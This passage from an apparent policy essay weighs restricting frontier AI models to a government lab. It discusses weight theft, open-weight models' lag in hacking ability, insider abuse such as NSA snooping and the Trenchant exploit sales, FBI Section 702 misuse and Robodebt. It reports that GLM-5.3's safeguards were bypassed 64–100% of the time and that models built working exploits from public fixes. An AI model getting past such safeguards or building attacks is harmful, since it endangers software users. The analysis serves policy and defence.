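The argument for government involvement is stronger for weights than for accounts. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report that found it may be impossible, without government assistance, to stop well-resourced attackers such as nation states from stealing weights. Companies cannot easily defend against a foreign intelligence service that may recruit staff, tamper with equipment and spend years on one target. But RAND's finding is a reason for the government to help protect weights, whoever owns them. Governments are also vulnerable to theft,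 as EternalBlue showed, and so are their suppliers. A manager at Trenchant, a defence contractor, sold hacking tools to a Russian broker.

A state that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, at least at first, because sharing it would give up the advantage. In the formula N × t × s × h, the theft would add very few people to N, but they would have the motive and skill to do a lot of harm. Publishing the model online would add everybody. Restriction has to prevent both, and a measure that stops a criminal gang may not stop a state.

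### One target or several

Forethought treats security as one of the main uncertainties about merging Western AI projects into one. Merging reduces the number of security systems that could fail, and a project close to the American government could use the government's best protection and would have more money to spend on security than any single company. But a single project would attract more serious attacks, and attract them earlier, which leaves less time to build defences. It could also be so big that it had more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined.

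Having fewer targets can reduce the risk of theft considerably. Suppose four companies have equally good models and each has a 5% chance per year of losing its weights. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses them is about 19%, and a thief needs only one success. A single project would be safer than the four together as long as its own annual risk stayed below 19%, which is more than three times the risk at each company. The advantage would be smaller in practice because real thefts would not be independent, since one spy service might use the same method against all four companies.

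The government could also set strict security standards for several companies or protect them itself, as Forethought suggests. In the example, cutting each company's risk from 5% to 1% would lower the combined risk to about 4% without a merger. Companies may not reach that standard, but comparing a government lab with well-protected companies is fairer than comparing it with companies left to defend themselves.

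Forethought thinks a single project would be better at keeping weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources to make a serious attempt and would have more reason to try. If so, centralisation would do most to prevent theft by terrorists and criminals, who are also the least able to steal weights from a company.

### How long before someone builds an equivalent

Even perfect security would not stop other developers from building equally capable models. The quickest way for that capability to become public is through open-weight models, and the best of these come from Chinese companies that an American government lab could not control.

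Several groups have measured how far these models trail. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released in June 2026, on 70 hacking tasks. The model performed about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated company network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from November 2025. AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

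The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model and also matched its hacking ability to that of a closed model from February. CAISI had earlier estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind in overall ability. The most recent estimate is from October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* compares GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, with closed models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many hacking tests.

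| Open-weight model | Measured by | Ability | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Separate hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Separate hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

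Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. So the estimates range from about four to eight months, depending on the model and the test.

AISI warned that its results, which showed a steady lag, did not predict whether open models would match the sudden leap that Mythos Preview had made. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then tested this directly, and reported in September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. Vonk (2026) gives the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. On known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 harder tasks that involved taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6% and GLM-5.2 zero. In April, Anthropic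 had expected many companies to reach this level in six to twelve months, but Zhipu did so with GLM-5.3 in less than five.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu too, and its tests cover only one skill. Epoch AI's index covers more. If Barry's six to seven months count back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the index puts the model at the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 may therefore match Mythos Preview at building exploits but trail it in other parts of hacking. Anthropic is not the only source of alarm, though, because CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model for hacking.

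GLM-5.3's safeguards offer little protection. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while none of those techniques worked on Anthropic's guarded models. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether at about $1,200. A criminal who could not get an account at a government lab could use GLM-5.3 instead.

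### What a few months can buy

Restriction therefore delays outsiders' access to each new capability by some months, and the benefit depends on how defenders use that time. Each new generation of restricted models renews the lead. In June, two months before GLM-5.3 appeared, Mythos 5 without safeguards built complete attacks on more than half of what appears to be the same set of Chrome flaws. The comparison is loose, because that figure counts flaws and the others count attempts, but Anthropic's partners clearly had a stronger tool by the time an open model matched their previous one.

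Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that the organisations in Project Glasswing used their head start to find in important software. Mozilla said in April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 in its Firefox browser. But a fix doesn't protect users until it reaches them. Mozilla publishes its fixes before it ships the updates that contain them, and an attacker can read a fix to learn what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 try to build attacks from the published fixes for six recent Firefox releases. It built working attacks against all six, for roughly $1,000 each. If a user loaded a malicious page, the attacker could read files on their computer.

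Slow updating shortens the head start. If an open model arrives after five months and a company takes three months to install updates, software makers have only two months to find and fix the flaws that threaten it. Companies that never install updates gain nothing. WannaCry, for example, hit computers that lacked a fix Microsoft had released two months earlier. Faster updates would also help against attackers who don't use frontier models.

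A government lab could also waste the head start. A lab that served only government bodies, unlike Glasswing, would have to find the flaws itself and report them, or lend the model out. Even government defenders may not get access. In April, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects critical American systems, had no access to Mythos Preview, although the NSA did, according to Axios reporting cited by Tech Brew.

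Closing all public access might lengthen the lag by ending distillation, though nobody has measured by how much. Zhipu came close to matching the ability to build exploits of a model that was never on sale, but it could have learned from other American models that were. Restricting only the newest model evidently left Zhipu enough other ways to nearly catch up.

It is also unclear how much harm follows when an equivalent model becomes available. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is only weak evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, because victims often take months to notice a break-in, and when an attacker runs a model privately, no company has logs to investigate.

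These lags all concern hacking or general ability, and AISI cautions against extending its results to other fields. A few months' delay would probably help less in biology. A software maker can write and ship a fix in weeks, but passing a law that requires DNA companies to screen orders, or stockpiling vaccines, can take years. If a government held back a model that could give novices real help with a virus, and an open-weight model matched it six months later, the government would have had little time to do anything except warn people.

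## What could insiders do with a model the public cannot use?

An outsider needs a leak, a theft or a rival's model to get around restricted deployment, but an insider already has access. Insiders in a government lab would include its researchers and system administrators, the contractors who run its computers, and the officials and soldiers in the agencies it serves. They would be far fewer than the users of a public model, and they would have had background checks. But they would have the strongest model, often without the filters placed on commercial models. They would also know roughly how the lab monitors its users, and a few could change what the lab records.

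In the formula N × t × s × h, vetting should lower t, but looser safeguards raise s. Access to classified targets, hacking tools or dangerous pathogens raises h, because a model adds more to what people who have it can already do. Companies have insiders too, so only the difference in insider risk between the two arrangements matters.

### Government models that refuse less

Some government users already have looser safeguards than the public. In 2025 Anthropic released custom models for American national security agencies. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the company listed as one improvement that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It wrote that the models went through the same safety testing as its other models and that only people who work in classified environments can use them. It gave no figures for how much less they refuse.

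A model that avoids classified material may refuse to summarise a secret report on a bomb plot for the analyst whose job is to stop it, so there is a good reason to make models more willing to handle such material. Training could do this without also making a model more willing to help with an attack, but it is unclear from Anthropic's announcement whether the change was that narrow.

Contracts can separately loosen the rules on how a model is used. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use its models to develop weapons, break into systems without the owner's permission or track people without their consent. But the company may adjust these limits to fit a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The company's *Expanding access to Claude for government* gives legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis as an example.

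In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) published contract documents that the news site The Intercept had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One version of a contract worth up to $200 million over two years asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI's spokesperson told Biddle that this version was an early draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that it does not appear in the signed contract. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then told the site a few hours later to disregard the confirmation. Either way, the Pentagon asked for the clause, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it.

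A government lab could set its own refusal rate without negotiating. Refusals matter for insider abuse because they are one of the few safeguards that can prevent harm without a supervisor having to notice anything, whereas audits happen after the harm. If a lab trains a model to help with break-ins because some of its users do them lawfully, the model will usually also help a user who is breaking in for private reasons, since the two requests look alike.

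### Searches by NSA staff

The most detailed public record of ordinary insider abuse comes from the NSA. In September 2013 its inspector general, George Ellard, answered a senator's question about deliberate misuse of the agency's surveillance systems. His letter (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2013) lists 12 substantiated cases since January 2003. He had two more investigations open and was reviewing another allegation.

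Most of the motives were personal. Eight of the 12 people spied on a spouse, a lover or an ex. One woman found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and used the system to collect that number's calls, which gave her recordings of her husband's voice. Another entered foreigners' phone numbers she had got at social events to make sure she was not talking to "shady characters". A member of the military searched a country's phone numbers to help learn its language.

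| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or review of logs | 4 | A search for an ex-girlfriend's six email addresses, discovered four days later |
| Polygraph test or the person's own admission | 5 | A search for a girlfriend's number in 2004, admitted in 2011 |
| Suspicion of a person under surveillance | 1 | An employee who had listened to women's calls for about five years |
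| Found by the agency, method not stated | 2 | An employee who had targeted three foreign women between 2001 and 2003 |

Most of the abuse that audits missed dates from 2004 or earlier, so the audits may have improved over the period. But they still missed the woman with the numbers from social events, who spied on her boyfriend in 2011 and admitted it during an unrelated investigation.

Ellard's list averages about 1.1 known cases a year, but the letter does not state how many people could search the systems. About one in 9,000 was caught each year if 10,000 people could, or one in 27,000 if 30,000 could. The true rate of abuse must be higher, because some people probably never got caught.

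The penalties were light. Seven of the 12 resigned or retired before the NSA disciplined them, and the other five lost rank, pay or access, or received a reprimand. The Associated Press' *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) overstated this when it reported that the NSA let workers retire before punishment in nearly every case. Ellard's letter mentions no criminal prosecutions, and in the one case where he reported the Justice Department's decision, the department declined to prosecute.

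One of the cases shows that a block inside the tool can stop a search immediately, but only if its designers thought to forbid that kind of search. The man who looked up his girlfriend in 2004 also entered his own home number, and the system rejected it because the number belonged to an American. It then returned the records of his girlfriend's phone because she was a foreigner. He did not admit what he had done until seven years later.

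Each of these cases harmed a few people, and one limit on the harm was the snooper's own time. The employee who spied on women for five years had to listen to the calls himself. A frontier model would remove that limit. It could translate and summarise every call, and an agent could monitor dozens of people without further effort from the person who started it.

### The anthrax letters

The worst case on record was much deadlier, and cases like it are much rarer. In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people fell ill and five died. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The Postal Service closed two mail-sorting centres, one for more than three years.

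After seven years and more than 600,000 hours of investigators' work, the department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. The letters contained the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", and at first the investigators did not know whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person had written them. In 2002 it became widely known that they were investigating Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory. They ruled him out after genetic tests linked the spores to a flask, RMR-1029, kept in rooms he had never been able to enter. Ivins had created the batch in that flask and looked after it.

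According to the department, Ivins acted because his life's work seemed likely to fail unless something unexpected happened, critics were attacking it in public, and he felt abandoned and was struggling with mental illness. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court ever tested the evidence.

The scientific part of that evidence is weaker than the department made it sound. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had commissioned, found that the genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source but did not prove it. The same mutations could have arisen independently in another batch, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. The spores also did not come straight from the flask, since someone would have had to grow more of them at least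 once. The committee could not estimate how much skill the work required, and thought it might have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. It took no position on Ivins's guilt and, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), did not assess the police work or any classified material.

These doubts are about who sent the letters and which flask the spores came from. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and later shared with laboratories around the world. According to the department, nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the strain. The spores therefore almost certainly descended from a laboratory's stock, so the sender was most likely someone with laboratory access, even if Ivins was innocent.

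A rate cannot be estimated from one attack, but the attack shows that a single insider may do more damage than hundreds of petty abusers. It also shows how an insider can complicate an investigation. The FBI asked laboratories to send samples of their anthrax for comparison, and Ivins was one of the scientists who did. The Justice Department argued that a disputed sample from Ivins had not come from the flask. The National Research Council thought the genetic evidence for this was weaker than the department had stated, but either way, investigators relied on a suspect for part of their evidence.

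Whoever sent the anthrax letters had no AI. It is uncertain how much a frontier model would help such a person, because the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested novices, and the sender may have been an expert with a containment laboratory. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, which limited the number of deaths. The most dangerous help a model could give a hostile expert is in making something that spreads. Biodefence scientists have one of the strongest claims to an unfiltered biology model, so a government lab would probably give them access.

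### The manager who oversaw the leak inquiry

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, the division of the defence contractor L3Harris that finds software flaws and sells hacking tools to the United States and its allies. Between about 2022 and 2025, he used his access to Trenchant's secure network to steal at least eight components of these tools, which he sold to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer (Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, October 2025). He had a record that would reassure most employers, having served in the Australian air force reserves and worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison (Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*).

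Prosecutors attributed the thefts to greed. According to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an article in the computer security newsletter Zero Day, Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over those years. The Russian contracts promised another $4 million, of which he collected about $1.3 million. He spent more than $718,000 on holidays. Williams told the court about depression, burnout and money worries, and his brother blamed the pressure of being the family's only earner. Greed and personal strain may both have contributed, and neither would have been easy to spot when Trenchant hired him.

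Trenchant kept its tools on a network with no internet connection, which stops hackers from reaching in but does not stop an employee from copying files onto a phone or portable drive, as Williams did. He also had "super user" rights, which let him see all activity and logs on the network. In October 2024, two and a half years after Williams first wrote to the Russians, the FBI warned Trenchant that some of its code had reached a foreign broker.

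Trenchant then opened an internal inquiry, with Williams supervising the person who ran it. The company suspended and later fired a developer on Williams's staff. The developer told the news site TechCrunch that, according to his colleagues, the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits, which he could not have done because he worked only on iPhones. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, noted that the man in charge of the leak investigation had fired the developer. Williams continued to sell tools, agreeing in June 2025 to an eighth sale for $500,000. He delivered that tool days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. In an interview that summer he told them how an insider could have got the code out, and he later admitted to using that method himself.

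The harm is hard to measure. The Justice Department's figure of $35 million came from Williams's own estimate of what two of the tools were worth. Zero Day reported that a judge ordered him to pay the companies $10 million. Both figures cover lost business and leave out any harm to the people whose devices the buyers may have attacked. According to the US attorney in Washington, the tools would have let Russia reach millions of devices. Williams's lawyer replied that the tools were unclassified commercial products and that his client had chosen the ones least likely to do harm.

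### Where the stolen tools may have gone

An iPhone hacking kit called Coruna may show what happened to some of them. *Coruna* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that the kit contained 23 exploits, which together made five complete ways into iPhones running software from 2019 to 2023. In February 2025, Google caught a customer of a surveillance company using parts of it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on hacked Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to selected visitors from one region. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance and gambling sites, where it attacked visitors regardless of location and searched their phones for cryptocurrency. *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones* (Underhill, 2026) puts the number of victims in the thousands.

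Google noted that the comments in the code were in native English, but it did not name a maker and wrote that it was unclear how the kit had spread. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes WIRED and TechCrunch on the kit's origin. In WIRED, a founder of the phone-security firm iVerify judged that the kit was very likely an American government tool. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna. The same post makes clear that the suggestion that Williams's sales put the kit into Russian hands is speculation.

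Williams is plausibly responsible for Coruna, but this is unproven. He learned that a broker in South Korea was reselling code he had sold to the Russians, so at least some of the stolen material spread. VPN Central's *Coruna iPhone exploit kit tied to Russian spies* reports that the US Treasury also said the Russian broker had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. But prosecutors have never disclosed which products the eight tools attacked. The earliest user that Google saw was also a surveillance company's customer, so the kit could have leaked through a legitimate buyer instead.

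Whoever let it out, Coruna spread beyond a few chosen targets, as EternalBlue had, and was used against anyone who visited a website that carried it. More than a year earlier, Apple had fixed the flaw behind the exploit that Google first recovered, so the victims were people with old software.

Williams stole tools that other people had made, and the authorities caught him partly because Trenchant could confirm that an outside seller had one of its products. An insider with a Mythos-class model could instead have it write new exploits, which would match nothing in the employer's collection when they turned up abroad. The model's logs would then be the main evidence, and a manager with Williams's rights might be able to read them or choose who reads them.

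### Are a few thousand insiders easier to watch than a billion users?

Supporters of restriction can reasonably reply that a government lab can vet everybody it admits, log every request and study its short list of users far more closely than a company can study the public. As a rough illustration, suppose software flags one request in 1,000 for a person to check. A lab with 5,000 users who each make 100 requests a day would have 500 to check daily, which a small team could manage. A company with a billion users who each make ten requests a day would have ten million to check.

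The lab would also know each person's job. If someone asks its model to find flaws in hospital software, the lab can check whether that is their assignment, while a company with a public model has to guess whether a stranger works for the hospital. The NSA's audits worked in much the same way, since an analyst has no official reason to search for an ex-girlfriend. One audit caught a man who had done so on his first day with access. A short list of users also helps investigators after misuse has happened. In the anthrax case, they scrutinised more than 1,000 possible suspects, and once they believed they had found the right flask, they could concentrate on the few people who had access to it.

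The cases give less support to vetting. Williams had worked in intelligence, the NSA trusted its 12 to search its systems, and by the Justice Department's account the man who kept the anthrax was also a trusted insider. The cases don't show that vetting is useless, because nobody can list the people it turned away. Still, t stays above zero in a vetted group, and causes such as a failing marriage, a stalled career or a taste for expensive holidays often arise after hiring. Polygraph tests and the admissions that came with them exposed several of the NSA cases, so repeated checks on existing staff probably do more than a single check at hiring.

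Logs have a different weakness because abuse can look like work. A search for a girlfriend's number stands out, but an exploit that an employee builds on assignment and then takes home on a phone does not, because the model's log would record only the assigned work. Monitoring the model would have to be combined with control over what leaves the building, and Trenchant's isolated network is an example of how easily that control can fail. The contractor whose login let hobbyists use Mythos Preview also had authorized access.

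A small group of users also makes it hard to learn from experience. A company with millions of users sees enough misuse attempts to tell whether a new filter works. Among a few thousand insiders, a serious betrayal might happen once in a decade or never. Ten years without one would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only yearly chances above about 26%. Even if the chance were one in ten each year, a lab would go ten years without a betrayal about a third of the time.

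The reply is therefore strongest for analysts and other ordinary users, whose requests someone else can check, and weakest for administrators and senior managers, who may control the checking. Cutting the number of users from 5,000 to 500 would probably prevent about nine in ten of the jealous searches, but the lab would still need nearly as many people to run its servers and read its logs.

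## How do agencies misuse tools they are allowed to hold?

The NSA employees who looked up their girlfriends knew they were breaking the rules. Agency misuse can affect many more people because staff are following their office's usual practice. The NSA listed 12 cases of misuse by individuals, while a single court opinion on the FBI describes more than 278,000 improper searches.

### FBI searches of foreign intelligence data

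The FBI was searching data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress added the section in 2008 to let the government compel American phone and internet companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, reviews the general procedures once a year, but no judge approves the individual targets. The FBI receives data on about 3% of the targets, those relevant to its own national security investigations.

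The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but it collects their messages when they write to a targeted foreigner. To wiretap an American for intelligence purposes, the FBI must first show a judge probable cause that the person is working for a foreign power. An agent who searches the Section 702 data for an American's name can read that person's messages there without showing probable cause. The rules therefore require the agent to be looking for foreign intelligence, to have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and to word the search so that it returns little else.

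The court's opinion dates from April 2022, and the government published a redacted version 13 months later. *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (McBrien, 2023) lists some of the people the FBI had searched for, including crime victims, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd. *Time to end the FBI's FISA follies* (Eddington, 2023) reports that one FBI office looked up people named in local police reports of homicides, including witnesses and the victims' relatives. An analyst also ran one search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the grounds that a foreign government was trying to influence it. Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the identifiers had strong enough foreign ties to justify the search, according to the Cato Institute, the libertarian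 think tank where Eddington works. *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023), a post by the privacy group EPIC on a later opinion, reports that the FBI also searched for a US senator and for a state judge who had complained to it about a police chief.

The figure of 278,000 overstates how many of these intrusions were deliberate. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) explains that until mid-2021 the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, and many staff therefore searched that data without knowing it. The FBI had chosen this default so that nobody would miss a warning of an attack. But the figure also leaves out any intrusions the auditors missed, because they could examine only a fraction of the searches.

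### How the searches came to light, and what changed

The auditors were lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is separate from the FBI and must report any violation it finds to the court. From about 2016 they saw improper searches increase. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practice violated both the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The FBI responded with new training and required staff to give a reason before viewing the results of a search for an American, but staff could pick the reason from a menu. Serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021.

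EPIC (2022) summarises an earlier inspector general's report, which found that FBI lawyers read the standard much more broadly than their auditors in the National Security Division did, and that poor communication between them delayed reports of violations to the court. In 2021 the court called the FBI's reading "unreasonably lenient".

Further changes followed, and the number of searches for Americans fell sharply.

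| Year to November | Searches for Americans | Main change during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Attorney general orders a new FBI audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Systems leave out Section 702 data unless the user asks for it; lawyers must approve large batches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated errors; lawyers must approve every batch |
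| 2024 | 5,518 | New law requires approval before almost every search for an American and an audit afterwards |
| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI abolishes the post of assistant director in charge of its audit office |

One investigation of foreign hackers produced most of the 2021 peak in searches for Americans, so 2020 is a better starting point. The count still fell by 86% between 2020 and 2022. The biggest change in that period was to the software's default setting. Violations had continued after earlier training and reminders. The early counts are probably too low, because staff mislabelled tens of thousands of searches in 2021, and more than 90% of those errors recorded a search for an American as a search for a non-American.

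The searches that remain mostly follow the rules. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) puts compliance at 98.5% between April and November 2024. It is a staff report that names only one board member, and the board had too few members to vote on it. Several officials told the inspector general they now worried that staff deterred from searching by paperwork and audits were missing threats.

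Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports the first increase since the reforms. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose much faster, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. These searches are the most open to political abuse, but the increase does not show misuse, since the FBI may have had good reasons for every one of them.

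The law bars political appointees from approving such searches. The FBI counts only its director as a political appointee, so Dan Bongino could approve them as deputy director, though he had not been a career FBI employee before he took the job in March 2025. The inspector general also asked the FBI to keep a record of requests the deputy director turned down. The FBI refused, arguing that only approved requests lead to searches. Without that record, nobody can check whether the deputy director treats similar requests alike.

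Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008 (Washington Examiner, *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*, 2026). Collection has continued because the law lets existing court orders run their course (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026), which they will do on 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). As of late November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress sat, possibly through the annual defence bill (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms, and have long wanted to require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications.

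Expiry dates have given Congress regular chances to tighten the rules, which it did in 2018 and 2024. But the executive branch may be able to get around an expiry date. Days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people through a simple calculation, without secret data or advanced software. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as undeclared income, and the person had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were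 years old.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The system would average the annual total of A$13,000 over the whole year and calculate that the student had A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. This method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

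Staff had previously made about 20,000 checks a year, and at its height the scheme started about that many each week. In 2021, a Federal Court judge approved a settlement with the victims and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

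A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal". Its account includes the suicides of people who had received debt notices. It also sets out a series of warnings that officials ignored or buried:

- In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The Commission found that the proposal put to the cabinet in 2015 was misleading and left this problem out.
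- In early 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told senior managers that the department was taking money from people who did not owe it.
- In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The government did not appeal, which would have led to a public ruling, and carried on.
- In 2017 officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating complaints about the scheme.
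- In 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that this was unlawful and while a test case was before the Federal Court. This was almost five years after the first legal warning and 32 months after Carney's ruling.

### From a lawful tool to an unlawful practice

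The FBI and the Australian department had different aims, but their practices went wrong in similar ways. First, both had a tool that took very little effort to use. The FBI's batch function let one person search for thousands of names with one stated reason. Income averaging spared Australian officials the work of contacting employers. The fall in FBI searches after 2021 suggests that even a little extra work matters, and officials named paperwork as one likely cause of the continuing decline.

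A frontier model would further reduce the effort needed for each use and its paperwork. Within minutes, it could write a separate, plausible reason for searching for each of 19,000 donors, and no lawyer could check them all properly. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI's audit office has built a training tool called Query Assistant, and its developers were exploring machine learning to help staff word their reasons. This could make the reasons clearer, but it would also remove some of the effort that makes an agent stop and think.

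Vague standards then let the use of a tool spread when it takes little effort to use. FBI staff had to judge whether a search was "reasonably likely" to find foreign intelligence, and the FBI's own lawyers favoured a loose reading. A model could help by applying one standard to everyone. Query Assistant already rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk, with an explanation. But the agency chooses the standard. If the FBI had built its loose reading into such a tool in 2020, the tool would have approved improper searches as consistently as Robodebt's formula produced false debts.

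Pressure for results discouraged officials from looking too closely at how they used their tools. The FBI feared missing an attack. Robodebt was supposed to save more than A$1 billion, so questioning its legality also meant questioning the budget. A model doesn't reduce this pressure and may add to it, because leaders who know it can check everyone may ask why it hasn't been used to do so.

Unlike the FBI's search system or Robodebt's formula, a model could refuse. It could recognise that a request to search for every donor to a campaign is unusual. But an agency under pressure would probably want a model that refuses less, and a government lab could supply one. A model is also less likely to refuse a request that looks routine. Each Robodebt calculation was ordinary arithmetic, and a model asked only to divide an income by 26 would have had no reason to object.

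Secrecy kept the people affected from complaining. Americans whose names the FBI searched generally never found out. Robodebt's victims received letters but could not see the legal advice that would have helped them. A classified model would be more like the FBI's database, because someone it wrongly flagged would be unlikely to learn that a model was involved.

Both agencies were also the main source of information about their own mistakes. The surveillance court relies on the Justice Department's reports, and in 2021 it said that a claim that there had been no crime-only searches for Americans in three months "strains credulity". The FBI also relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the rules on assessments, which are inquiries it can open without evidence of wrongdoing, according to Congress's audit office (GAO, 2026). The FBI admits that this probably undercounts the breaches.

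A model could help most with auditing. It could record every request, the reason given and the documents retrieved, and a second model could check the whole record. If a lawyer needs five minutes per search, checking every search from 2025 takes about 620 hours, but checking those from 2021 would take about 247,000 hours, or more than 120 years of full-time work. Auditing every search became practical only after the number of searches had fallen sharply. With a model doing the first check, agencies could use a tool heavily and still audit it fully.

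Even a complete log records only what someone has decided to log. The FBI's main search system had a filter that let staff select people who had been in contact with a target and read their messages. Nobody had counted this as a search, so the system kept no record of it. The Justice Department's lawyers, who had no access to the system, learned of the filter in about August 2024, and the FBI switched it off early the next year until it could log the filter's use. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff thought the harm was probably minimal, because the filter mostly narrowed searches that FBI staff had already made.

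A model could create a larger gap of the same kind. The strictest rules apply when a search term, such as a name or phone number, identifies an American. An analyst could ask a model which people in Ohio have been criticising American policy in messages to a certain embassy. The question names nobody, so on a literal reading it might need no special approval, yet the answer could be a list of Americans. Agencies would need to rewrite rules based on search terms before using a model this way.

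### Did the system work?

Defenders of these agencies can fairly say that courts, auditors and inquiries found and stopped both abuses. The FBI case supports them more strongly, because outsiders with clearance corrected the programme even though it was classified. ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023), a statement from the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, stressed that all the violations in the 2022 opinion happened before the main fixes. The inspector general credits oversight for both the discovery of the violations and the improvement.

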